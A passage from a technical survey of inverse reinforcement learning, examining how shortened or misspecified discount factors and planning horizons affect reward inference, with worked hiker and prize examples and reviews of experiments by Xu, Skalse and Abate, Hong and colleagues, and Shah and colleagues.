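The policy-counting argument does hold if the learner can use only a narrow class of rewards. Suppose there are bakeries one, two and three steps from the restaurant, each with a pastry worth 3. The learner knows that walking has no reward and that dinner is worth between 0 and 10. There are eight possible policies, since the person can either stop at or pass each bakery. At γ̂ = 0.9, four of them can be optimal: passing none, only the nearest, the nearest two, or all three. At γ̂ = 0.5, even the best dinner is worth only 2.5 from two steps away, so the person passes either none or only the nearest. Below γ̂ = 0.3, the only optimal policy is to pass none.

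Now suppose someone who values dinner at 2 once walks past the farthest bakery by mistake. A learner with γ̂ = 0.9 can explain this by a dinner worth more than 4.1, and it then predicts that the person will pass all three bakeries. A learner with γ̂ = 0.5 has no reward that explains the walk, so it must treat the walk as a mistake. The shorter horizon prevents overfitting here only because the learner cannot assign a separate reward to each step. Lists of features restrict rewards in this way. A cap on rewards can too, if the algorithm also requires a minimum margin between the person's action and the alternatives. Xu and colleagues' version of Ng and Russell's program has both a cap and a margin, so γ̂ may restrict that program more than it restricts the class in their theorem.

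Standard learning theory shows how much a smaller class would help. Suppose the learner considers K policies, and one of them agrees with all N observations, which come independently from a fixed distribution of situations. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy differs from the person's in at most a share

(log K + log(1/δ)) / N

of situations from the same distribution. With 50 observations and δ = 0.05, the share is at most 20% for a class of 1,000 policies and 34% for a class of a million. For all 4¹⁰⁰ policies, the formula gives 283%, which guarantees nothing.

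This guarantee applies only to predicting actions, and it requires the class to contain a policy that fits the observations. Someone who really values dinner at 10 and has a discount factor of 0.9 passes all three bakeries every evening. At γ̂ = 0.5, the learner would have to treat two of those choices as mistakes, no matter how often it saw them.

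## What experiments with shortened horizons found

The theorem gives only weak reason to expect a shorter horizon to help, so the evidence for using one comes mainly from experiments. Xu and colleagues ran their experiments in small simulated worlds where they knew the person's full policy, so they could check the learner's choice in every state.

### Four small worlds

Each world is a grid of squares. The simulated person has nine actions in every square and a 10% chance of moving at random.

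| Task | Size | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 in each of four randomly placed goals, 0 elsewhere |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 in each of six randomly placed goals, 0 elsewhere |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10, with ten coloured objects | 3 on objects of one outer colour, 1 on objects of the other, 0 elsewhere |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10, with ten coloured objects | 1 near both colours, −1 near only the second, 0 elsewhere |

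Xu and colleagues generated ten random versions of each task and varied how many state-action pairs the learner saw. For linear programming, the person's discount factor was γ0 = 0.99. Maximum-entropy IRL has no discount factor, so for that method they gave the person a fixed horizon of 20 steps and tried shorter horizons for the learner.

The score is the number of states in which the learned policy picks a different action from the person. This is a rough substitute for the loss of value that the theorem bounds. With nine actions per square, several first steps towards a goal are often almost equally good. A learner that picks a different one from the person loses almost no value, but this counts as one error, the same as walking away from the goal.

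Xu and colleagues removed the L1 penalty from Ng and Russell's program to isolate the effect of the horizon. The linear-programming experiments therefore compare shortening the horizon with using no penalty, and do not show whether shortening the horizon works better than the L1 penalty.

### How errors changed with the horizon

Both algorithms made the fewest errors with an effective horizon shorter than the person's, in all four tasks and at every amount of data. When data were limited, errors generally fell as γ̂ rose from near zero, then climbed sharply as it rose further. Xu and colleagues plot the error counts without tabulating them, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

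With plentiful data, linear programming made few errors at the lowest γ̂, because it could match the person's actions one state at a time, but it made more as γ̂ rose. Maximum-entropy IRL still needed a moderate horizon. Its reward is a weighted sum of features, so it can't reproduce each action separately.

Overfitting does not easily explain why linear programming got worse at long horizons when it had plenty of data. If the data cover every state, any reward that meets the program's constraints reproduces the person's policy exactly, whatever γ̂ is. So the errors must come from states still missing from the data, or from the program failing to find such a reward.

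The way Xu and colleagues handle missing states may contribute to errors at long horizons. The program requires the person's action in every state, so where an action is missing, they treat the walk as if it ended there. While inferring the reward, the program therefore counts only an unseen square's own reward as its value. The planner then uses the real map, on which the walk continues. Continuing can add up to γ̂/(1−γ̂) times the largest reward, which is 1 times at γ̂ = 0.5 and 99 times at γ̂ = 0.99. The two values for an unseen square can therefore differ much more when the horizon is long, which could produce errors without any overfitting.

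The maximum-entropy experiments changed the demonstrations along with the horizon. For each horizon, Xu and colleagues generated new walks of that length and kept the total number of steps the same. With 100 steps, a horizon of 20 gives five walks and a horizon of 5 gives twenty, each from a random starting square. In the gridworlds, the person heads for the nearest goal, so the later part of a long walk probably adds little. The shorter horizons may have done better partly because their demonstrations were more varied. Someone with a fixed set of recordings would not get that benefit. Xu and colleagues considered cutting fixed walks into overlapping segments but rejected the idea because it undercounts visits to the states at the end of each walk.

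### Why the scarcest data favoured a long horizon

In the experiments, the best γ̂ started high, fell sharply as the amount of data increased, and then gradually rose again. If overfitting were the only factor, it would have started low and risen steadily, as it does in the bound.

Xu and colleagues attribute the high starting point to extrapolation. When the learner has seen very few states, its estimate of the person's policy is poor at any horizon, but a long horizon at least lets it extend what it has seen to nearby unseen states. This is plausible because a goal eight steps away keeps 92% of its value at γ̂ = 0.99 and 43% at γ̂ = 0.9, but only 0.4% at γ̂ = 0.5. A tiny spurious reward close by would outweigh the goal there.

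The explanation does not follow from their theorem, though, because nothing in the bound represents the benefit of extrapolating. If the explanation is right, the advantage of a long horizon should appear mainly in unseen states. Xu and colleagues could have tested this directly by counting errors separately for seen and unseen states, but they report only the combined count.

A shorter horizon helped most clearly with a moderate amount of data, which is probably the paper's most important result for sparse feedback. With the least data, a much shorter horizon would have removed the learner's main way of generalising.

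### Choosing the horizon by cross-validation

When the person's horizon is unknown, Xu and colleagues use cross-validation to choose γ̂ from the demonstrations. They set aside 20% of the observed state-action pairs and draw 20 values of γ̂ at random between 0 and γ0. For each value, they infer a reward from the other 80%, plan with it, and count how often the planned action differs from the person's action in the pairs they set aside. They keep the γ̂ with the fewest errors.

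They compare this choice with an "oracle" that trains on all the observed pairs and picks γ̂ by checking every state, including those the person never demonstrated. The two methods' errors were nearly equal in all four tasks, and the cross-validated γ̂ consistently gave fewer errors than γ0. The comparison with γ0 is more useful because it does not rely on information that a real learner would lack.

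The search tried few long horizons. On average, fewer than two of the 20 discount factors were above 0.9, and the largest was about 0.94, which corresponds to a horizon of about 17 steps, compared with 100 for the person. The range also excluded γ0 and everything above it, so cross-validation was bound to choose a value below γ0. The evidence that shorter horizons are better comes from comparing the errors at the chosen value with those at γ0.

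Cross-validation is also least reliable when feedback is sparsest. Ten observed pairs leave two for validation, so each of the 20 candidates can make at most two errors, and many are likely to tie. With more data, the person may visit the same square several times. If the data are split by pair rather than by square, the same pair can appear in both the training and validation sets, and a learner can score well by memorizing it.

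More validation data would not show whether the reward is right. A dinner worth 10 at γ̂ = 0.9 and a dinner worth 58.3 at γ̂ = 0.5 both have a value of 7.29 when viewed from the bakery. The two learners make identical predictions about every evening there, so cross-validation can't distinguish between them.

### Receding horizons in robot control

Other researchers shortened the horizon to save computation. In receding-horizon control, a planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first step, and plans again from its new position. MacGlashan and Littman's *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (2015) brought the idea to IRL for small problems with hand-designed features.

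*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) extended the use of shortened horizons to simulated robots and a car-racing game. Its learner infers a cost, which is a negative reward. At each step, the learner samples many sequences of K controls and gives more weight to those with a lower estimated cost. It compares the resulting movements with the expert's next K steps, adjusts its cost estimate to reduce the difference, and carries out one control.

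They varied K on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a task of 1,000 steps, where the expert scored about 3,222.

| Steps ahead, K | Final score | Simulated steps needed to stay above 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | never reached |
| 20 | 3,072 | under 1 million |
| 100 | 3,083 | over 10 million |

Looking 20 steps ahead was almost as good as looking 100 ahead and needed about a tenth of the simulation. Looking five steps ahead was much worse. The longest horizon scored highest by a negligible margin, so these results give no sign that a shorter horizon improved the final result. Xu, Gao and Hsu did not vary the number of demonstrations in this experiment, so it can't show whether the horizon affects overfitting. It does show that a learner can ignore most of a long task while inferring the cost and still perform well, if the next 20 steps are informative enough.

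### Route choice in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies a different kind of horizon to a road network with about 200 million states. The researchers trained reward models with up to 360 million parameters on roughly 110 million trips. Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), assumes that a traveller considers every possible path for the first H steps and then follows the best route to the destination.

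RHIP therefore still counts rewards beyond its horizon. The Google Maps researchers contrast this with MacGlashan and Littman's method, which assumes all rewards beyond the horizon are zero. In the street example, a two-step horizon of that kind leaves out the dinner when the person is at the bakery, so the learner has to explain the walk by something closer. With a two-step horizon, RHIP still counts the dinner and only simplifies its model of how the person gets there.

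RHIP becomes a version of maximum-entropy IRL when H is unlimited and the Boltzmann-rational model when H = 1. When H = 0, it becomes maximum margin planning, an older method that always follows the best route. H = 10 was the most accurate setting and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL.

Shortening the horizon improved accuracy only slightly. In nine test cities, RHIP's preferred route exactly matched 50.3% of driving trips. Maximum-entropy IRL with the same reward model matched 50.1%, and the Boltzmann-rational model 49.9%. A baseline that combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties matched 42.7%, so nearly all of the improvement over it came from learning a reward rather than from the choice of H. The researchers used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, a p-value of 0.122.

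They suggest that H = 10 did best because it describes people better. Drivers may weigh all the nearby options and think only roughly about the rest of the journey. With so many trips, this seems more likely than reduced overfitting, although some roads will have had little traffic. A limited horizon can thus improve IRL by modelling behaviour more accurately. If that is what happened here, the best H depends on how people plan, and collecting more trips would not make it grow indefinitely.

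### A lower discount factor in offline imitation

*Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (Ahn, Shim and Lee, 2024) studies learners that can't try out actions. Each learner has to infer how the environment responds to its actions from one expert recording and a larger collection of recordings of mixed quality. A long horizon can compound mistakes about the environment, so the paper's bound on the imitator's loss has the same trade-off that Jiang and colleagues found in planning.

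As Ahn and colleagues lowered the discount factor γ in two existing algorithms, DemoDICE and SMODICE, performance got steadily worse. The algorithms compare how often the learner and the expert visit each situation but discount only the learner's visits. When γ is low, the learner's late steps count for little, while every step of the expert's recording has the same weight. The learner can then match the expert's visit frequencies more closely by behaving differently from the expert.

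In a small example with three states, the expert takes the longer of two paths 60% of the time, and each recording lasts three steps. Ahn and colleagues show that the uncorrected objective recovers the 60% only at γ = 0.5. Solving their equation at γ = 0.9 gives a learner that takes the longer path about 86% of the time. A high γ causes the mismatch when recordings are this short, but a low γ causes it with the long recordings used in practice.

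Ahn and colleagues' correction starts the learner's simulated runs at many points in the recordings, instead of only at the beginning. They chose the starting points so that early and late steps have roughly equal weight after discounting. Starting points from the single expert recording alone gave the learner too little variety, so they used the whole collection.

The corrected algorithm worked well across discount factors from 0.6 to 0.99 in tests on simulated robots. With the full collections of at least 850 recordings, lowering the discount factor made no clear difference, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to the errors about the environment being small. When they cut the collection to 40 expert and 80 random recordings, the best discount factor was below 0.99 for three of the four robots, though each result is an average of only three runs. They suggest that learning from recordings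 is stable for the exception, HalfCheetah, even without regularisation.

They also ran 1,000 small random worlds with one expert recording and between 5 and 100 imperfect ones. A lower γ gave the best results, but high values did better as the number of imperfect recordings grew. Xu and colleagues' bound implies a steady rise, which these results match more closely than Xu and colleagues' own IRL experiments do. But the extra recordings mainly provided information about how the environment works, which Xu and colleagues' learner already had. The result therefore supports the older argument about planning with an inaccurate model of the environment, and is little evidence about inferring a reward from few demonstrations.

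### Tests of the learned reward under changed conditions

Almost all of these scores measure how closely the learner matches the person's behaviour, or how well it performs, in the environment where it learned. A learner can score well there even if its reward is wrong. In Nottingham, for example, the map data wrongly marked a stretch of road as private because of a gate that never closes. The Google Maps model corrected this by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward, which improves the routes but isn't evidence that drivers value the gate itself.

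Xu, Gao and Hsu tested their learned cost under changed conditions. They inferred it from noise-free demonstrations, then added random disturbances to the robot's controls and replanned with the same cost. They compared the results with f-IRL, which also learns a reward, and with generative adversarial imitation learning, which transfers only a policy. The scores below are returns under the strongest disturbance, as a share of the expert's return without disturbances. The expert's figures come from a separate experiment with the same level of noise.

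| Robot | Expert | Receding-horizon IRL | f-IRL | Copied policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Walker | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Ant | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

On Hopper and Walker, planning again with a learned reward or cost worked far better than reusing a copied policy. The Ant results are hard to interpret because the expert could barely function under so much noise. The test changed only how reliably the controls worked, not the robot or its task.

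Xu, Gao and Hsu did not vary K in this experiment, so it does not show how a short horizon affects the learned cost. Their method also models noise in the controls explicitly, which may account for its advantage over f-IRL. They warn that planning over short stretches could tie the learned cost to the planner used, and leave transfer to other planners for future work.

The Google Maps researchers tested each region's reward model in other regions and found that accuracy dropped. They interpreted this as evidence of local preferences. The drop could also mean that the models had fitted local roads in ways that don't generalise, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. They did not report how the drop depends on the horizon H.

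Xu and colleagues kept the same map throughout their gridworld experiments. Since the true reward is known in these gridworlds, a more direct test is possible. One could infer a reward at several values of γ̂, change how the squares connect, plan on the new map with the person's own γ0, and measure the loss under the true reward.

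## How a wrong horizon changes the values that are inferred

We can use a short calculation to predict much of what such a test would show. A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can still explain everything a person does by attributing different values to them.

### Moving future value into the present

Suppose a person's policy is optimal for the reward R at their own discount factor γ0, and let V* be the optimal value of each state. A learner that assumes γ̂ can explain the same policy with the reward

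R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + (γ0 − γ̂) × expected V*(s′)

where s′ is the next state. To check this, add the future value to both sides, discounted by the learner's γ̂:

R̂(s, a) + γ̂ × expected V*(s′) = R(s, a) + γ0 × expected V*(s′)

The right-hand side is the person's action value Q*. Its maximum in each state is V*, so V* is also the optimal value function for R̂ at γ̂. Every action has the same value under both explanations, so the same policy is optimal. A Boltzmann-rational person would also choose each action with the same probability under both explanations. More observations of this person in this environment therefore can't distinguish between them. The rescaled reward in Xu and colleagues' proof differs from R̂ only by shaping.

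A hiker at a car park can go home, which is worth 1 to them, or walk to a hut and then on to a summit with a view worth 10. Neither stretch of the walk is worth anything in itself. With the hiker's discount factor of γ0 = 0.9, the view is worth 9 from the hut and 8.1 from the car park, so the hiker sets off. A learner that assumes γ̂ = 0.5 can explain this choice by adding 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 to the reward for the first stretch and 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the reward for the second.

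| Action | True reward | Learned reward | Action value in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the hut | 0 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Walk from the hut to the summit | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Enjoy the view | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Go home from the car park | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The learner fits the hiker's behaviour perfectly, but it wrongly infers that the hiker enjoys the walk for its own sake, when the walk is a means to an end.

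If the learner's horizon is too long, the added term is negative. A hiker with γ0 = 0.5 values the view at 5 from the hut and 2.5 from the car park, and still sets off. A learner with γ̂ = 0.9 can explain this with a reward of −2 for the walk to the hut and −4 for the walk from there to the view. It then wrongly infers that the hiker dislikes walking, when the hiker is only impatient.

Planning algorithms can use the same identity deliberately. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) start with a guess h at the value of each state. They add (γ − γ̃) × h(s′) to the reward and train the agent with a lower discount factor γ̃, which makes the problem easier. If h equals V*, the agent can act optimally while considering only the next step. They then gradually raise γ̃ and shrink the added reward until the agent is solving the original problem. They can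 do this because they know which part of the reward they added. An IRL learner has only the total reward and would need the person's γ0 to subtract the right amount.

### Rewards attached to places

The formula for R̂ needs a reward that can differ between actions, because different actions lead to different places. Many IRL methods, including Ng and Russell's linear program, assign rewards only to states. If the person's own reward also depends only on the state, the learner can use

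R̂(s) = R(s) + (γ0 − γ̂) × (the largest expected V*(s′) over all actions)

This again makes V* the optimal value function at γ̂. With being at the summit worth 10 and being at home worth 1, the learner now assigns 3.6 to the car park and 4 to the hut, so it infers that the hiker likes being in the car park.

The best action stays the same as long as γ̂ is positive, but the differences in value between actions shrink to γ̂/γ0 of their original size. To match a Boltzmann-rational hiker's choice frequencies, the learner also has to multiply all the rewards by γ0/γ̂, which is 1.8 here.

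If the person's reward does depend on the action, there may be no state-only reward that explains their behaviour. For example, suppose two paths lead from the hut to the summit in one step each, and the hiker always takes the prettier one. A state-only reward gives both paths the same value, so it can't explain this preference at any horizon.

### Which explanation the learner chooses

Other rewards may fit as well as R̂. If the hiker always acts optimally, even the true reward is consistent with the walk at γ̂ = 0.5, because the view is worth 2.5 from the car park and going home is worth only 1. But a learner that fits choice frequencies would have to reject the true reward. At β = 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational hiker sets off 97% of the time, while the true reward with γ̂ = 0.5 predicts only 68%.

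If the walk's own value is correctly set to zero, the learner can fix this only by raising the value of the view from 10 to 32.4. It then identifies what the hiker wants but overestimates how much they want it.

A penalty on large rewards pushes the learner in the opposite direction, towards rewarding means, and shortening the horizon strengthens this bias. The learner can explain the choice at the car park by assigning a reward of 8.1 to the first stretch or 32.4 to the view, and an L1 penalty favours the first stretch because its reward is smaller. With the correct discount factor, the rewards would be 8.1 and 10. The penalty would still favour the first stretch, but by so much less that a modest preference for rewarding final outcomes could overcome it.

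### New paths and longer plans

The difference between R and R̂ matters as soon as the environment changes. Suppose the park authority reroutes the second stretch so that it leads back to the car park. The hiker can no longer reach the summit, so they would go home and collect their 1. A learner that has stored 3.6 and 4 for the two stretches walks in circles instead. At γ̂ = 0.5, it values the circuit at

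(3.6 + 0.5 × 4) / (1 − 0.5²) ≈ 7.5

and at a discount factor of 0.9 the figure is about 38. In both cases, the learner never goes home, although the circuit is worth nothing to the hiker. Planning with the hiker's own discount factor doesn't help, because the error is already in the reward.

Storing the added reward as a function of the next state doesn't help much either. The second stretch leads to the car park, so it then earns 0.4 × 8.1 = 3.24 instead of 4. This makes the circuit worth about 7.0 at γ̂ = 0.5, and the learner still prefers it to going home. Potential-based shaping avoids this kind of loop by subtracting reward whenever the planner leaves a good state, but R̂ has no such term.

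Changing the horizon can lead to the wrong behavior even if the paths stay the same. Suppose the hiker can also wait at the hut. Waiting is worth nothing to them and delays the view by a step, so they never do it. The learned reward for waiting is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, because the hut is a valuable place to be. At γ̂ = 0.5, waiting forever is worth 7.2 and going on is worth 9, so the assistant goes on, as the hiker would. But at a deployment discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 36 and going on only 13, so the assistant stays at the hut and never reaches the view. The same happens at any deployment discount factor above about 0.66. The assistant counts the view's future value twice, once in the learned reward and again in its own planning.

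### Misjudging how much a delayed reward is worth

Suppose a person chooses between a prize worth 1 that arrives after one step and a prize worth 3 that arrives after five. The learner is given the value of the smaller prize and must infer the value of the larger one. There are no rewards along the way, so the learner can't wrongly infer that the person values a step toward a prize for its own sake.

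A person with γ0 = 0.7 takes the smaller prize, because 0.7 is more than 3 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.50. A learner that assumes γ̂ = 0.99 infers from this choice that the larger prize must be worth less than 1/0.99⁴, or about 1.04. A person with γ0 = 0.99 waits for the larger prize, and a learner that assumes γ̂ = 0.5 infers that the larger prize must be worth more than 1/0.5⁴ = 16.

| Person's γ0 | Choice | Correct conclusion about the later prize | Learner's γ̂ | Learner's conclusion |
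|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 after one step | below 4.16 | 0.99 | below 1.04 |
| 0.99 | 3 after five steps | above 1.04 | 0.5 | above 16 |

Both learners rule out the later prize's true value of 3. Suppose an assistant could immediately deliver either that prize or an alternative worth 1.5. With no delay, the person would prefer the prize however impatient they are, but an assistant that inferred a value below 1.04 would deliver the alternative. An assistant that inferred a value above 16 would give up something worth 10 to obtain the prize.

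If the larger prize arrives d steps after the smaller one, the learner's threshold is wrong by a factor of (γ0/γ̂)^d. This factor grows exponentially with the delay, so small errors in the discount factor matter most for distant goals. With γ0 = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.98, the threshold is wrong by 4% for a delay of four steps and by a factor of about 2.8 for a delay of 100 steps.

### No guarantee for even a tiny error

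In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that without restrictions on the reward, even the smallest error in the discount factor leaves the learner with no useful guarantee. They point out that published estimates of how people discount future rewards vary widely, so a learner will rarely know the exact value.

Their theorem uses the STARC distance to measure how different two rewards are. To compute it, they first remove differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, which come from shaping, the overall scale of the reward, and how an action's expected reward is split among its possible outcomes. The STARC distance is half the distance that remains between the two rewards. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 means the rewards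 are nearly unrelated, and almost all pairs of rewards are about this far apart. The distance depends on the transition function and on a discount factor, here called γ₃.

Let f_γ be a behavioural model that turns a reward into a policy using the discount factor γ. The learner assumes f_γ₁, and the person actually behaves according to f_γ₂. The learner's model is ε-robust to this misspecification if four conditions hold:

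- If the learner's model with one reward gives the same policy as the person's model with another, the two rewards are at most ε apart.
- If the learner's model gives the same policy for two rewards, those rewards are also at most ε apart.
- The learner's model can produce every policy that the person's model can.
- The two models are different.

The theorem applies to every model f_γ whose policy stays the same under reward shaping with γ. The optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models all meet this condition. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, then f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂ for any ε < 0.5, any γ₃ and any non-trivial transition function. A transition function is non-trivial if the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state.

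Skalse and Abate explain the mechanism with two routes to the same place, one direct and one a detour through an intermediate stop. Adding γ₁x to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting x from the reward for leaving it has no net effect on the detour's value when the discount factor is γ₁, but changes it by (γ₁ − γ₂)x when the discount factor is γ₂. If γ₁ = 0.9 and x = 500, the detour gains 450 on the first leg and loses 500 on the second. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can't distinguish this reward from the original. But at 0.89, the detour's value rises by 5, so if the direct route was better by 3, the detour is now better by 2.

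The proof uses a reward that consists only of shaping, together with its negative. At the discount factor used in the shaping, both rewards make a planner indifferent between all policies, so they produce the same behaviour. At any other discount factor, they rank policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1. If γ₃ differs from γ₁, shaping with γ₃ gives two opposite rewards that the learner's model can't distinguish, which breaks the second condition. If γ₃ equals γ₁, shaping with γ₂ gives two opposite rewards under which the person behaves identically. Any reward the learner infers from that behaviour is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

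This result describes the worst case. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor reversed the choice only because x was 500. If x could not exceed 100, the same error could change the detour's value by at most 1, and the direct route would still be better. The theorem allows x to be as large as necessary, while most practical algorithms tend to select smaller or simpler rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards could weaken the result, provided the true reward stays within the restricted set. They also describe a version for likely rewards, in which robustness among simple rewards is enough if the true reward is probably simple and the learner tends to select simple rewards.

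They prove a similar theorem for errors in the transition function. An error in the temperature of the Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy model is harmless by their measure, because it changes only the scale of the reward.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They study learners that choose the reward parameters that make the observed actions most probable. They measure the behavioural model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model predicts each action with the correct probability and grows as its predictions get worse.

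Hong and colleagues' first result is also negative. When actions are continuous, a tiny divergence between the assumed and actual behavior can accompany an error in the inferred parameters almost as large as the parameter space allows. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the learner sees one choice. The person behaves as the learner assumes, except that people with one extreme kind of reward are vastly more likely to pick numbers in a narrow interval around the observed one. The observed choice is therefore strong evidence for that extreme reward, but the learner misses it. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because someone would have to design the bias around the exact actions in the dataset.

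Their positive result requires each action's log-probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c in every direction. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the average is over the states the person visits. They also limit the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause:

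average divergence ≤ 2 × |A| × Rmax × |γ̂ − γ0| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ0))

for |A| actions and rewards between −Rmax and Rmax. As γ̂ approaches γ0, both limits shrink to zero, so a slightly better estimate of the person's horizon gives a slightly better guarantee.

The second limit is very loose for large errors. With four actions, Rmax = 1, γ0 = 0.9 and γ̂ = 0.5, the limit is 64, but the divergence between two such policies can't exceed about 5.4. The limit is more useful for indicating that small errors have limited effects than for estimating the size of those effects.

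The curvature condition explains most of the disagreement with Skalse and Abate. Shaping changes a reward without changing any action's probability, so there is no curvature in that direction. The positive result can therefore apply only to families of rewards that exclude shaping. Hong and colleagues assume exactly one reward fits best and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. They also assume that a learner with the correct behavioural model would recover the true reward from the data it has. The bound therefore leaves out the error from having few demonstrations, which may be the larger error when feedback is sparse. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique reward, and that Hong and colleagues largely leave open the question of when the curvature condition holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

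Their experiments on short-sightedness used three gridworlds with the same structure as the choice between prizes. The simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth more, and moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner had to infer only the goal's value, and it assumed the person was more patient than they really were. As the error in the discount factor grew, so did the error in the goal's value, but small errors in the discount factor caused only small errors in the value. The learner used the person's exact policy and could not assign rewards to individual steps, so the test excluded both sampling error and the hiker problem.

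Another experiment used behaviour from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The learner estimated the landing pad's position more accurately as Hong and colleagues made its model of the players closer to their actual behaviour. This suggests that better models of people help, at least when there is only one number to learn.

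Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward itself because nobody can put an upper limit on the resulting loss of performance without knowing where an assistant will use that reward. Some environments amplify even small errors, and in the hiker example, rerouting one path was enough to do this.

### Varying only the assumed horizon

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the learner used one horizon both to infer the reward and to plan with it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) varied the assumed horizon but kept the robot's own planning horizon fixed, so their results show more clearly how a wrong horizon affects the inferred reward.

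Their robot sees no demonstrations. It arrives in a room where a person, Alice, has been acting for T steps, and sees only the state she left behind. It considers the sequences of T actions that could have led to that state, and looks for a reward that makes the state likely. For example, if a vase stands unbroken where Alice could easily have knocked it over, she probably cares about it. The robot adds the inferred reward to an incomplete instruction, such as "go to the purple door".

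The robot performed worse when it assumed too small a T. If Alice has taken only one or two actions, they could have served many different goals, so the robot learns little about what she wants.

When the assumed T was too large, the robot still learned what to avoid, because a vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence that Alice protected it. But it undervalued tasks that Alice had been working on. In one environment, she had put two apples in a basket. If the robot assumed she had taken 100 steps to do this, it would infer that she didn't care much about apples. Similarly, the learner that assumed too much patience undervalued the later prize, because it assumed that the person would have waited for the prize if they had valued it highly.

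A long assumed horizon can also make the evidence hard to explain under any reward. In another environment, Alice had put a battery in a toy train, which stops after ten steps without a new battery. If she had been there for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to do this, which fits almost no goal. The robot's performance fell in this environment too.

Shah and colleagues found that performance fell gradually, at worst to what the robot would have achieved by following the instruction alone. A learner that relied entirely on the inferred reward would not have the instruction to limit the damage. In these tests, T is both how far ahead Alice plans and how long she has been acting, so the results don't carry over directly to a wrong discount factor. The tests also used small gridworlds with hand-designed features. Shah and colleagues warn that real people make long plans with many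 parts, and that a robot that assumes too short a period might infer bad rewards from the part of a plan it sees.

### Long plans seen in short pieces

Short records of many people, which Steinhardt and Evans warn about, cause the same problem. Two people who act differently on the same day may have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to election polling. A two-point rise in a candidate's support could come from 2% of voters switching to her, or from 6% switching to her and 4% switching away. Polls of different people each week can't distinguish the two.

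Their model, in which the person enjoys 99 days of boring work, mispredicts only day 100, when the person reaches their goal. A learner that assumes a short horizon can avoid that error too. Suppose the goal is worth 100, the person's discount factor is 0.99, and the learner assumes 0.9. The formula for R̂ then assigns a reward of about 3.4 to the first day of work, rising to 9 on the last. This reward predicts every action correctly, including the one on day 100, but still implies that the person enjoys the boring work.

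Rohin Shah, first author of the study with Alice, notes in an introduction to the post that the worry about short records would disappear if the learner had the person's entire policy. Having the entire policy would solve the problem of missing data, but it wouldn't correct a wrong discount factor, because R̂ already reproduces the person's action in every state.

Steinhardt and Evans suggest focusing on predictions closely tied to the person's goals instead of on overall accuracy. They also consider the objection that a learner that understands someone's goals should better predict the details of their behaviour, such as how they study and not only whether they do. This doesn't reassure them, because simpler models sometimes predict better than models of the underlying mechanism. For example, language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted better than models built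 on grammatical structure. Even if the details help, they can't distinguish R from R̂ in the original environment, because both rewards predict the same details there.

### When the error does little harm

Most of this may not matter to a designer who only wants to imitate the hiker. If a learner plans with R̂ and γ̂ in the original environment, it takes the same actions as the hiker and does equally well by the hiker's standards. This holds only if the learned reward fits the hiker's behavior in every state, the deployment horizon stays at γ̂, and the learner finds the best plan.

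A few demonstrations rarely meet the first requirement. Suppose the person with γ0 = 0.7 took the smaller prize, and the learner with γ̂ = 0.99 concluded that the larger one is worth less than 1.04. The person now starts two steps from the larger prize and one step from the smaller. They choose the larger, which is worth 1.47 to them from there, while the smaller is worth 0.7. The learner predicts the smaller prize unless its estimate lies between 1.01 and 1.04. The environment and the learner's horizon are unchanged, but the learner has never seen a choice from this position.

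The learner must find the best plan because R̂ can rank the other plans incorrectly. At γ̂ = 0.5, walking to the hut and waiting there forever is worth 7.2 under the learned reward and going home is worth 1, although the hiker would rather go home. If imperfect training or a safety restriction kept an assistant from reaching the summit, it could end up waiting at the hut.

When these requirements hold, the environment can change somewhat without causing harm. Suppose a ranger sometimes closes the second stretch and sends walkers back to the car park. The learner sets off however often this happens, and the hiker does the same unless the path is closed more than about 97% of the time. If going home were worth 5 instead of 1, the hiker would stay at home once closures exceeded about 77%. A wrong horizon is therefore least harmful when the person strongly prefers their plan to the alternatives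 and the new environment still lets that plan succeed fairly often.

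## People who discount inconsistently or plan only a few steps ahead

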